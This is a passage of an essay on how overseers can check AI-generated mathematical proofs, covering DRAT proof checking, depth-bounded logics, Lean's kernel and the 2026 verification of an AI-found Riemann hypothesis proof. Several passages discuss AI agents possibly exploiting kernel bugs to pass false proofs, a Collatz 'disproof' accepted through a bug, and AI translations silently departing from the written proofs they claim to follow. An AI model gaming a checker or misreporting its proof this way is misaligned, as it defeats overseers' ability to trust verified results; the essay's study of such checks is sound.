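Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022), in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, counted the lines exactly. For 100 holes, Cook's proof adds 26,169,100 clauses, the lists of alternatives that make up such a proof. Their own proof, which uses further auxiliary variables, adds only 2,456,527. They also ran two leading solvers, which on this problem essentially search for resolution proofs. The solvers' proofs grew exponentially and were far longer than both of the others beyond 10 holes. For up to 7 holes, however, a trimmed version of one solver's output was the shortest proof known, so definitions shorten the proof only when the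 problem is large enough.

By the counts in Cook's construction, his proof for 100 holes defines 333,300 new variables. An overseer can check each definition in the same simple way, by confirming that the variable on the left is new. Chew, de Colnet and colleagues (2024), in *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of Parity for Resolution and CDCL*, explain why this is enough. Such a definition leaves the possible values of the original variables unchanged, so if the enlarged problem is contradictory, the original was too. The definitions are therefore a conservative extension. Tseitin (1968), who proposed the rule for adding them, noted that resolution can do without the rule but that it greatly shortens derivations. Lemmas in Gentzen's system are likewise dispensable but just as useful.

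A stronger proof system can also shorten these proofs without new variables. Suppose one premise is that an odd number of n variables are true, and another is that an even number of them are. The contradiction is obvious to a person, but Chew and colleagues prove that resolution almost always needs an exponentially long proof if the two premises are written with the variables in different, randomly chosen orders. In earlier experiments, solvers ran out of time at about 50 variables. A stronger system has proofs of roughly n log n lines that introduce no variables. Grosof and colleagues cite a similar system with short proofs of the pigeonhole principle.

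These systems gain their power from a rule that can add a clause that does not follow from the premises, as long as a test shows that the clause cannot make consistent premises contradictory. An overseer who banned only new names would still allow this rule, even though it adds an assumption. To ban all steps that introduce something new, the overseer would have to restrict rules of inference as well as vocabulary.

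### Counting suppositions

An overseer could measure additions instead of banning them. D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, propose a measure for propositional logic. The "scandal" is Hintikka's name for the old puzzle of how a deduction can teach us anything if its conclusion is already contained in the premises. Hintikka's solution counts new individuals, so it treats all propositional reasoning as uninformative. D'Agostino and Floridi object that propositional reasoning is probably intractable, meaning no method can decide every case in a reasonable time. It seems odd to say that someone already has information they have no feasible way to extract.

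They attribute the difficulty to what they call virtual information, which the premises do not contain but which a reasoner must temporarily consider to reach the conclusion. The name comes from virtual particles in physics, which appear out of nothing and quickly vanish. Suppose we know that a parcel went by train or by lorry, that if it went by train it arrived on Monday, and that if it went by lorry it arrived on Monday. To conclude that it arrived on Monday, we first suppose that it went by train, then suppose that it didn't, which means that it went by lorry, and see what follows in each case. The premises don't establish which supposition is true. Each is an auxiliary hypothesis that we later discharge.

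D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay (2013) turn this into a scale in *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics*. An argument's depth is the number of times it nests a case split, which means supposing a statement true, then supposing it false, and following up both cases. The parcel argument has depth one. At depth zero the reasoner can suppose nothing and may use only simple rules, such as inferring B from "A or B" and "not A".

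For an argument of depth two, imagine a shop with four rules. It closes on rainy Mondays, on dry Mondays, on rainy days other than Monday, and on dry days other than Monday. The shop is obviously closed, but we can't prove it with a single supposition. If we suppose that it is raining, we still have to consider both the case where it is Monday and the case where it isn't.

At depth zero, a program can decide in time proportional to the square of the problem's size whether a conclusion follows. Every greater fixed depth also has a polynomial limit on its running time, but the limit is higher because the search has more combinations of suppositions to try. If a problem has 1,000 statements that we might suppose true or false, there are 1,000 choices at depth one, about a million pairs at depth two and about a billion triples at depth three. Together, the systems of all depths cover the whole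 of classical propositional logic.

The suppositions need not bring in new vocabulary. Splitting into cases is a form of cut, because the supposed statement can vanish from the result. In an earlier thesis, *Investigations into the Complexity*, D'Agostino studied a system that cannot eliminate its cuts but can restrict them to pieces of the theorem. The system therefore keeps the subformula property, and its arguments avoid some of the repetition that cut-free systems require. D'Agostino and colleagues note that an idea similar to limiting nested suppositions was implicit in Gunnar Stålmarck's work, and that related methods are now widely used to verify software.

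### A budget for assumptions

Depth lets an overseer limit suppositions by degree instead of banning them. The overseer could accept any step of depth zero without further explanation, since a program can quickly confirm it. For deeper steps, the AI would have to write down what it supposes and where each supposition ends, so that the program need only check the depth-zero reasoning within each case. The AI does the hard part, choosing the suppositions, and a poor choice only makes the check fail. A lower limit would suit a reader who has to keep all the open suppositions in mind, but depth measures how much computation is needed, and people may find other things difficult.

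The pigeonhole principle shows how such an allowance could mislead. If suppositions must be pieces of the problem, no fixed depth can cover the principle for every n, because a proof of fixed depth would translate into a resolution proof of polynomial length, and Haken showed that none exists. With Cook's definitions, the individual steps become shallow. Any premise of the smaller problem can be derived by supposing it false and then splitting into cases at most once more, however many pigeons there are. An overseer who limited only the depth of suppositions would therefore reject the argument without definitions but could accept it, one step at a time, with them. Definitions would need their own allowance, or a rule that admits them freely once a program has confirmed they are proper definitions.

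Depth also depends on details of the logic that have little to do with the argument. In the 2008 system, the inference from "A or A" to A has depth zero. The 2013 system treats the two halves of "A or A" as if they were different statements, so the same inference requires a supposition. Adding argument by cases as a basic rule would reduce the parcel example to depth zero. To compare the depths of two AI systems' arguments, one would first have to choose one set of rules for both.

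The most serious limitation of these results is that they cover only propositional logic. Boolos's inference and the example with jump numbers depend on generalising over all numbers, or over all properties of numbers, which a count of suppositions doesn't measure. In first-order logic, as Buss notes, no computable function of a theorem's length can bound the length of its shortest proof, with or without lemmas. An overseer could still limit what an AI's argument may introduce, but could not work out from the theorem alone how high that limit has to be.

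## How does a proof checker handle constructions that nobody has read?

An overseer can let an AI system introduce anything and have a program test each addition. Engineers already treat satisfiability solvers this way. A solver receives a list of clauses, such as "a or not b", and looks for values of the variables that make every clause true. If it finds them, anyone can check the answer by substituting them into the clauses. If it reports that none exist, users need a proof, because solvers are complicated and may have bugs.

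The SAT competitions validate solvers' results with a proof format called DRAT. Heule (2016), in *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker*, explains that each line of a DRAT proof either adds a clause to the list or deletes one. The proof is complete once it has added the empty clause, which offers no alternatives and so cannot be true. As in the stronger proof systems for the pigeonhole principle, an added clause must not make a consistent list contradictory, but it need not follow from the clauses already on the list.

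### Testing a clause that does not follow

The test relies on a simple procedure called unit propagation. If a clause contains only one literal (a variable or its negation), that literal must be true, so the checker crosses out the opposite literal wherever it occurs. This may leave other clauses with only one literal, and the checker then repeats the step for those. It stops when it can cross out nothing more, or when it has crossed out every literal in some clause, which is a contradiction.

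To test a new clause, the checker first supposes that all its literals are false and runs unit propagation. A contradiction shows that the clause follows from the list, so the checker accepts it. Otherwise, the checker continues:

1. Take the literal that the proof lists first in the new clause.
2. Find every clause on the list that contains the negation of that literal.
3. Resolve the new clause with each of these, by joining the two and leaving out the negated literal.
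4. Confirm by unit propagation that every result follows from the list.

Take these six clauses, which come from an example of Heule's:

1. a or b or not c
2. a or c or d
3. a or not b or not d
4. not a or not b or c
5. not a or not c or not d
6. not a or b or d

All six are true when a, b and c are true and d is false, so "not a" does not follow from them. It still passes the test. The clauses that contain its negation, a, are the first three:

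| Resolve with | Result | Suppose the result is false | Unit propagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clause 1 | not a or b or not c | a and c are true, b is false | Clause 5 makes d false, which leaves nothing in clause 6 |
| Clause 2 | not a or c or d | a is true, c and d are false | Clause 4 makes b false, which leaves nothing in clause 6 |
| Clause 3 | not a or not b or not d | a, b and d are true | Clause 4 makes c true, which leaves nothing in clause 5 |

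Heule's full example has two more clauses, which make the list contradictory. Its proof starts by adding "not a", using these same three checks.

The addition is harmless because all seven clauses are true if we keep the values that made the first six true but switch a to false. The switch makes the new clause true, along with clauses 4 to 6, which contain "not a". Clauses 1 to 3 contain a, which is now false, but b, c and "not d" keep them true.

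Buss and Thapen (2021), in *DRAT and Propagation Redundancy Proofs Without New Variables*, give the general proof. Suppose some values make every clause on the list true but make the new clause false. Switching the chosen literal to true makes the new clause true, and it can make an old clause false only if that clause contains the literal's negation. For each such clause, the checker has confirmed that removing the negated literal and adding the literals of the new clause gives a clause that follows from the list. Since every literal in the new clause was false before the switch, some other literal in the old clause must have been true, and the switch doesn't affect it. No addition can therefore turn a satisfiable list into a contradictory one, so if the list ends up containing the empty clause, the original list was contradictory.

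The same test admits definitions, for which extended resolution has a special rule. In an example from Buss and Thapen, a new variable x stands for "p and q". Three clauses express this:

- x or not p or not q
- not x or p
- not x or q

For the first clause, the chosen literal is x. Since x is new, no clause contains "not x", so there is nothing to check. For the second clause, the chosen literal is "not x", and only the first clause contains x. Resolving the two gives a clause that contains both p and "not p", which is always true. The third clause passes in the same way. If x had already been in use, the checker would have had to compare the definition with the earlier clauses about x, and most attempts to give x a second meaning would fail.

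Buss and Thapen describe these additions as clauses that hold "without loss of generality", a phrase mathematicians use when they assume something for convenience. A stronger version of the rule lets us assume that if any pigeon is in the first hole, it is the first pigeon, because exchanging the names of two pigeons leaves the premises unchanged.

Whether a DRAT clause is acceptable depends on everything currently on the list, whereas a lemma stays true however many premises we add later. For example, adding the clause "x" is harmless if the list contains only "x or y", but not if it also contains "not x". The checker therefore has to keep track of exactly which clauses are present. It can allow deletions without a test, because removing a clause cannot create a contradiction. To save time, Heule's checker, DRAT-trim, departs slightly from the format by ignoring deletions of single-literal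 clauses. Heule warns that this can make a valid proof fail or an invalid one pass, so the program alerts the user when it ignores such a deletion.

Checking the definition of a new variable was easy, but Buss and Thapen noted in 2021 that solvers still had no broadly applicable method for choosing useful ones.

### What Lean's kernel checks

DRAT handles only propositional logic, so mathematicians who want to check ordinary theorems use programs with a richer language. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. Its main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that any new proof can use.

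Lean is based on type theory, in which every expression has a type. The number 3, for instance, has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. The kernel, a small part of Lean, can therefore check a proof by checking that the expression has the right type.

People and AI systems rarely write these expressions out in full. They write shorter instructions, and another part of Lean, the elaborator, fills in the rest. According to the online discussion *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), the elaborator has bugs and may produce an incorrect proof, which the kernel should then reject. As with AlphaGeometry's language model, nobody has to trust the elaborator.

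The kernel treats new material in an argument as follows:

| Addition | What the kernel requires |
| --- | --- |
| Lemma | A proof whose type is the lemma's statement. Later proofs can then cite the lemma by name. |
| Existence claim | A proof, which usually consists of a witness and a proof that the witness has the property. An argument that uses the claim must work for any object with the property. |
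| Definition | An expression of the right type that uses only things already defined |
| Axiom | A meaningful statement, with no proof |

An author who uses an axiom of choice can also prove by contradiction that something exists, without naming a witness. If an argument derives C from an auxiliary hypothesis H, the result has the type "if H, then C", and an author who wants C alone has to prove H. A forgotten hypothesis would therefore be visible in the theorem's statement.

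If we trust the kernel and the axioms are true, we can take each accepted theorem to be true, since its proof uses only the axioms and things that the kernel accepted earlier. We don't need to read the lemmas, or even most of the definitions. Suppose an AI system defines "smooth" in a way that no mathematician would recognise and proves a thousand lemmas about it. These are correct lemmas about an odd concept. If they lead to a theorem that doesn't mention smoothness, the odd definition doesn't make that theorem less reliable.

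A definition in the theorem itself is different, because it affects what the theorem means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The example states that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. In Lean, however, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, but nobody can prove it. An error that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the kernel would accept a proof.

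The reader also has to look at the axioms, which a single command lists for any theorem. Most work in Lean relies on three standard ones:

- **Propositional extensionality:** two statements that imply each other are equal.
- **Quotient soundness:** if we group objects by some relation, related objects land in the same group.
- **Choice:** if a type has any members, we may pick one.

An unfinished proof contains the placeholder "sorry", which appears in the list of axioms. Rute would not rule out extra axioms completely, since an author might reasonably assume an earlier result that is too hard to verify in Lean. But Rute thinks each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

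Someone could also doubt Lean's logic itself. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large sets. A mathematician who accepts those axioms therefore has good reason to accept Lean's rules.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, mathematicians had to decide whether to accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read. Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers and equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis states that all the function's other zeros are complex numbers with real part ½. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this means the number of primes below any limit is as close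 as possible to the predicted number.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. By his account, he set the direction by combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and Claude then far outpaced him. Claude suggested, among other things, chaining together about √X "theta lifts" when dealing with primes up to X. A theta lift turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the proof.

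Alpöge published no written proof, only about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that only one file contained any comments. The final argument takes up 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools for it, including established theories that were missing from Lean's library.

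The online map *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* describes two of the modules as "the whole claim". One defines four statements, including a generalisation of the hypothesis to a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The other proves these four statements and the Riemann hypothesis by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 modules.

Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard's post on Xena had set out four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof:

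1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

The Lean and Mathlib communities adopted these four criteria. On 21 November, they certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof met all of them.

Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. In this statement, every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part ½, unless s is 1 or is −2(n + 1) for some natural number n. The formula uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The statement excludes s = 1 because the zeta function is mathematically undefined there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

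Other AI-generated proofs can be harder to assess on this point. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, but Buzzard found that for around 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with verified code could easily have assumed so.

**Compiling** the code means running it through Lean to confirm that it produces complete proofs without errors. This can require a powerful computer. In September 2026, Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents had written 13 million lines of code and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, 29,500 of which were used in the final proof. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.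 For the Riemann hypothesis, Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules without errors on the day of the announcement (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By the next day, dozens of people had done the same, and they all obtained the same exported proof.

Code can compile and still prove the wrong theorem, because an author could have changed a definition so that "Riemann hypothesis" referred to something easier. To rule this out, members of the community wrote a separate challenge file that isolates the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, Comparator and a special mode of the checker con-leche, compared this statement with the one that Alpöge's code proves, and the two were identical. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte and that the theorems depended on only the three standard axioms.

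To guard against bugs in the kernel, the communities ran several checkers on the proof. They used an exported version that contains only data, because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles. Buzzard compiles AI-generated code in an isolated environment because it could in theory delete files. Sutherland's copy of the export is about 62 gigabytes.

| Checker | Programming language | Result |
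| --- | --- | --- |
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | Accepted |
| nanoda | Rust | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Lean | Accepted, after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps for five modules |
| con-leche | Lean | Accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| con-ron | Rust | Accepted |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time had neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it uses one kind of type that they did not support. A newer version of con-leche handled the type.

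Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, repeated the main checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and got the same results. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a version with only about 76,000 lines. They had to rewrite the proof to shorten it this much. Jay reports that an earlier attempt to delete unused code could remove only about 8% of the proof. The earlier version is more than 200 times as long as the new one, but Rubinstein did not have to compare their lemmas or constructions, because the theorem statements were identical and six kernels, including two variants of the official one, accepted the new proof.

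Torres describes a contrasting case from the day of Alpöge's announcement. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months reading the draft. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil wrote that readers had reported problems, which AI models had helped them find. Masullo's proof was far shorter than Alpöge's and people could read it, but that made it harder to establish whether it was correct.

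### What if the checker has a bug?

All of this depends on the kernel, which is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. de Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a fix was ready within an hour of the bug report. The independent checker nanoda also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug, but only in a version that was a week out of date.

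A few days after the false proof appeared, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof checker Isabelle, questioned the value of independent checkers in the Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. He compared storing full proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it breaks down when the first one does. He acknowledged that Isabelle has had bugs too.

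De Moura's report, published two days later, partly answers this. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for more mistakes. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. The Collatz case required two different bugs in two programs, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. But a second checker helps only if it is independent of the first. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied the relevant part of the design.

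Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that Lean's developers had found very few serious bugs of this kind before 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people began to worry that an AI agent would secretly exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this in Lean without being asked, but thought the developers had to respond anyway.

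They responded partly by adding more checkers. Breitner counts 36 in a public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena. Lean now comes with four checkers besides the official kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*), and one command runs them all on a proof.

The developers also began to use checkers with their own correctness proofs. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote one such checker, con-leche, and the proof that it is consistent. The proof shows that for any definitions and theorems con-leche accepts, some interpretation in set theory makes all the theorems true. A contradiction can't be true under any interpretation, so con-leche can never accept one. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker and addresses doubts about Lean's logic.

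The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also undermine the guarantee. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would have to occur in both languages' compilers to cause the same error in both checkers.

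The argument is also slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. A kernel bug could in principle have let a faulty correctness proof through. Even then, a false theorem would get through only if its proof happened to exploit a mistake in con-leche and the other checkers also accepted that proof.

An overseer might be more concerned that Claude helped both to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and to check it. Claude wrote one of the checkers that accepted the proof, and ran Sutherland's and Rubinstein's checks at their request. I don't think this seriously weakens the result. Excluding con-leche and con-ron still leaves the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, which have different authors. Sutherland and Rubinstein also published what others need to repeat their checks.

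Size may become a bigger obstacle. De Moura says one Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. The current method exports an entire proof and has each external checker check all of it, which will not work at that scale. Lean's developers are therefore working on more compact export formats and ways to check only what has changed.

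## What does a machine-checked proof leave for people to judge?

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but people still have to judge whether it is the theorem they wanted. For that, they need to read the formal statement and the definitions it depends on.

Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A number n above 1 is prime if 1 and n are the only numbers that divide it. Suppose an AI system writes this definition in Lean but leaves out "only", so that 1 and n just have to divide n. Every number above 1 then counts as prime, and the conjecture has a one-line proof, because any even number above 2 equals k + k for some k above 1. Lean would accept this proof, and the theorem could still be named "Goldbach's conjecture".

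Now suppose the same faulty definition occurs only inside the proof of a theorem that doesn't mention primes. The proof may need the claim that a prime that divides a product also divides one of the factors. Under the faulty definition this claim is false, because 4 is "prime" and divides 2 × 6 but divides neither 2 nor 6, so the kernel would reject any proof of it. If the kernel accepts the whole argument, the argument has used only properties that the faulty definition has, and the theorem is true.

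Definitions in a statement usually depend on other definitions. "Prime" depends on "divides", so a mistake in "divides" could make Goldbach's conjecture trivial even if the definition of "prime" looked correct. A reader has to check each underlying definition until they reach ones that other people have already vetted. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained the statement.

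### Proofs of the wrong statement

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, lists two ways in which a "Lean certificate" can be unsatisfactory or even worthless when an AI system wrote the proof without supervision from a Lean expert:

- The proof adds axioms beyond the standard three, or relies on malicious metaprogramming, which is code that interferes with how Lean processes other code.
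- The formal statement contains a subtle error that makes it provable on a technicality. Tao considers this a particular risk if an AI system also wrote the statement.

Programs can catch most problems of the first kind. For the second kind, somebody has to compare the statement with what people meant.

Erdős Problem 124, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, shows how small the difference can be. In late 2025, Boris Alexeev gave a formal statement of it to Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, and Aristotle proved the statement in Lean. The problem starts with several different bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) for each base d add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once.

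The difficulty depends on whether 1 counts as a power of each base. In the formal statement it did, and then a short argument is enough:

1. Take any power x above 1. For each base d, the powers of d below x are 1, d and so on up to dᵐ⁻¹, where dᵐ is at least x. They add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
2. Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, the powers below x add up to at least x − 1 over all the bases.
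3. If the powers below x can make every number up to their total, adding x therefore extends the range without leaving a gap. Starting from 1, we can reach every whole number.

Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Li posed a harder version in 1996, in which 1 does not count and the bases have no common factor. Without 1, the total in step 2 falls short, and the bases 3, 4 and 7 cannot make 5 or 6. Aristotle's proof is correct but doesn't settle this version. The formal statement was a defensible reading, since Erdős's later wording left it unclear whether 1 should count. A checker could not have resolved that ambiguity, because both versions are well-formed statements.

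A definition can also have a meaning in Lean that it lacks on paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, imagine a textbook that defines N as the least n for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation is x + y = n, it has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n, so neither N nor r exists. But Lean's function for the least member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. In Lean, N is therefore 0 and r is 1, and the remark is a true theorem about r, even though r does not exist under the textbook's definition.

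Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide in general whether such an N exists, even when given answers about which programs eventually stop. This rules out a translator that can always determine whether a definition makes sense. People can still settle particular cases, and here one line of algebra was enough.

Ordinary mistakes may be a bigger problem in practice. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI systems had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations. Hales lists the project among the year's milestones, but Bastounis and colleagues quote members of the Lean community who looked at the results. Meta's paper reported that the system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one in that book without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether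 the translations were faithful.

### The written proof and the Lean proof

Even when the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the written proof that accompanies it. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. At x = 0 that factorisation gives −1 instead of 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean check confirmed the claim without revealing the error in the written proof.

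An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean uses the proof as a guide and revises its code until Lean accepts it. The code passes if it proves the theorem, even if the system silently repaired an error in the written proof or took another route. If the written proof is wrong, a faithful translation will fail, so any code that passes must depart from the written proof.

The paper's main example concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A famous problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved it. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a flow that starts from rest, is driven by an external force, and reaches unbounded velocity in finite time. OpenAI, as quoted by Simon Willison, says the agents found the solution in about 88 hours and another model,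 GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean.

Bastounis and colleagues found that parts of the two versions do not correspond. Lemma 8.6 of the written proof takes a function F of two periodic variables and gives a function whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F. The lemma uses m + 4 derivatives of F to control m derivatives of the solution, whereas the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5.

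The Lean version needs the extra derivative because it sums a series differently. Both versions break F into waves with frequencies k. Reversing the derivative can multiply a term by a factor of the frequency, so m + 4 derivatives of F leave terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³. These terms have a finite sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies. The Lean version relies on a general lemma that uses the fourth power instead of the third, so it needs m + 5 derivatives.

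The versions differ more substantially in the proof that a certain flow problem has only one solution. Both proofs take two supposed solutions and bound the effect of pressure on the difference between them. The written bound depends on the size of that difference in a large region. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply the difference varies, so the two bounds are hard to compare. This extra dependence arises because the written proof cites a theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses a simpler case of that theorem, which requires introducing a derivative.

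None of this undermines the formally proved theorem. The kernel checked that the Lean lemmas are true and that they lead to the theorem, and the written proof was not part of its input. The lemma with m + 5 derivatives is true, though weaker than the written version, and the Lean proof can use the extra derivative because F has derivatives of every order. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is right. A news report by Reed (2026) misreads the dispute by treating the changed bound as an error that leaves the result unsettled.

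OpenAI describes the contents of its code repository as formalisations of the "results" in the papers. Read literally, that description covers the theorems but not the arguments used to prove them, so the mismatches would not contradict it. But a reader could easily conclude from the successful check that the written proof is correct too. For example, someone who wanted to cite the four-derivative bound in another paper could not rely on the Lean code for it. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that written proofs of this kind need the same peer review as any others.

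One could instead have an AI system translate the finished Lean proof back into English. Bastounis and colleagues reply that someone would then have to check that the translation is faithful too. This is a fair objection, although the translation would at least be based on an argument known to be valid. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoids the problem, as Torres points out, because it came with no written version that could differ from it, but this also left people with only the code to learn from.

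### Is it enough to know that a theorem is true?

On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three new AI-assisted results in decreasing order of how "digested" they were:

| Result | What people could read |
| --- | --- |
| Fluids without viscosity can break down with no external force (Euler equations) | A human-readable proof |
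| Fluids with viscosity can do so too (Navier–Stokes equations) | A paper with a broadly clear strategy, still in need of a proper write-up |
| The generalised Riemann hypothesis | Lean code only |

Experts had expected the strategy used for the second result, which is to compute an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao expected the Riemann hypothesis result to take some time to digest, but noted that mathematicians at least had a human author to ask. All three results have Lean proofs, so machine checking does not explain their places in this order.

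Lean may even lead mathematicians to postpone the explanation. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Lance Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes how researchers had begun using Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing an explanation people could follow. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on similar problems, held back one result because its Lean verification was unfinished.

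A certificate is arguably enough, because it prevents people from accepting false conclusions, which is what an overseer most needs. Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation, and a checked proof contributes to both even if no one can follow it. Lean began as a project for proving computer code correct, and people who use such proofs mainly want the guarantee. A reader of Fortnow's post compares unexplained proofs to the Risch algorithm, a mechanical method for finding integrals. The reader says the algorithm offers no insight into how it gets an answer, yet gives most people who need to compute integrals exactly what they want.

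The record so far supports this confidence. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) observed on the day the proof was announced that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction, while several without one had. Aaronson still worried that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit bugs in Lean to prove something false, but saw no sign of it here and bet that the proof would stand.

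Aaronson also thought that mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could "explain and distill and reconstruct the ideas for themselves", which would probably take years. According to him, AI had already proved a weaker form of the hypothesis that had most of the same implications for number theory. If so, much of what a full proof could add lies in its methods, which gives mathematicians a reason beyond curiosity to understand it.

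Tao (2026) made a similar argument about Navier–Stokes five days before OpenAI's announcement. Engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well, so a proof either way would not radically change their work. It would mainly be valuable for preparing the next advances, and Tao feared that a largely AI-generated solution could spoil the problem for that purpose. Bastounis and colleagues quote a declaration in which 25 Fields medallists likewise call solving problems a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Bastounis and colleagues add that if people accepted a wrong written proof of the Riemann hypothesis because Lean had verified a different proof, they would wrongly believe they understood the problem.

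These arguments show that an unexplained proof is less valuable to mathematics, but not that it is unsafe to rely on. For a theorem in familiar terms, a careful reading of the statement and a sound check of the proof are enough to justify using it. The case for understanding is much stronger when the conclusion contains a new concept. Suppose an AI system proves that every "tame" network, a term it defined itself, resists a certain kind of failure. The kernel can confirm the theorem even if no network is tame, or if the only tame networks are too small to matter. Somebody has to understand what "tame" means to know what the theorem implies for real networks.

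## How do human referees deal with an unfamiliar idea in a proof?

Mathematicians reading a proof closely check how each line follows from earlier ones, but they usually let the author introduce whatever objects and definitions the argument needs. They are more suspicious of lemmas, and they reliably reject a false lemma if it is short enough to test.

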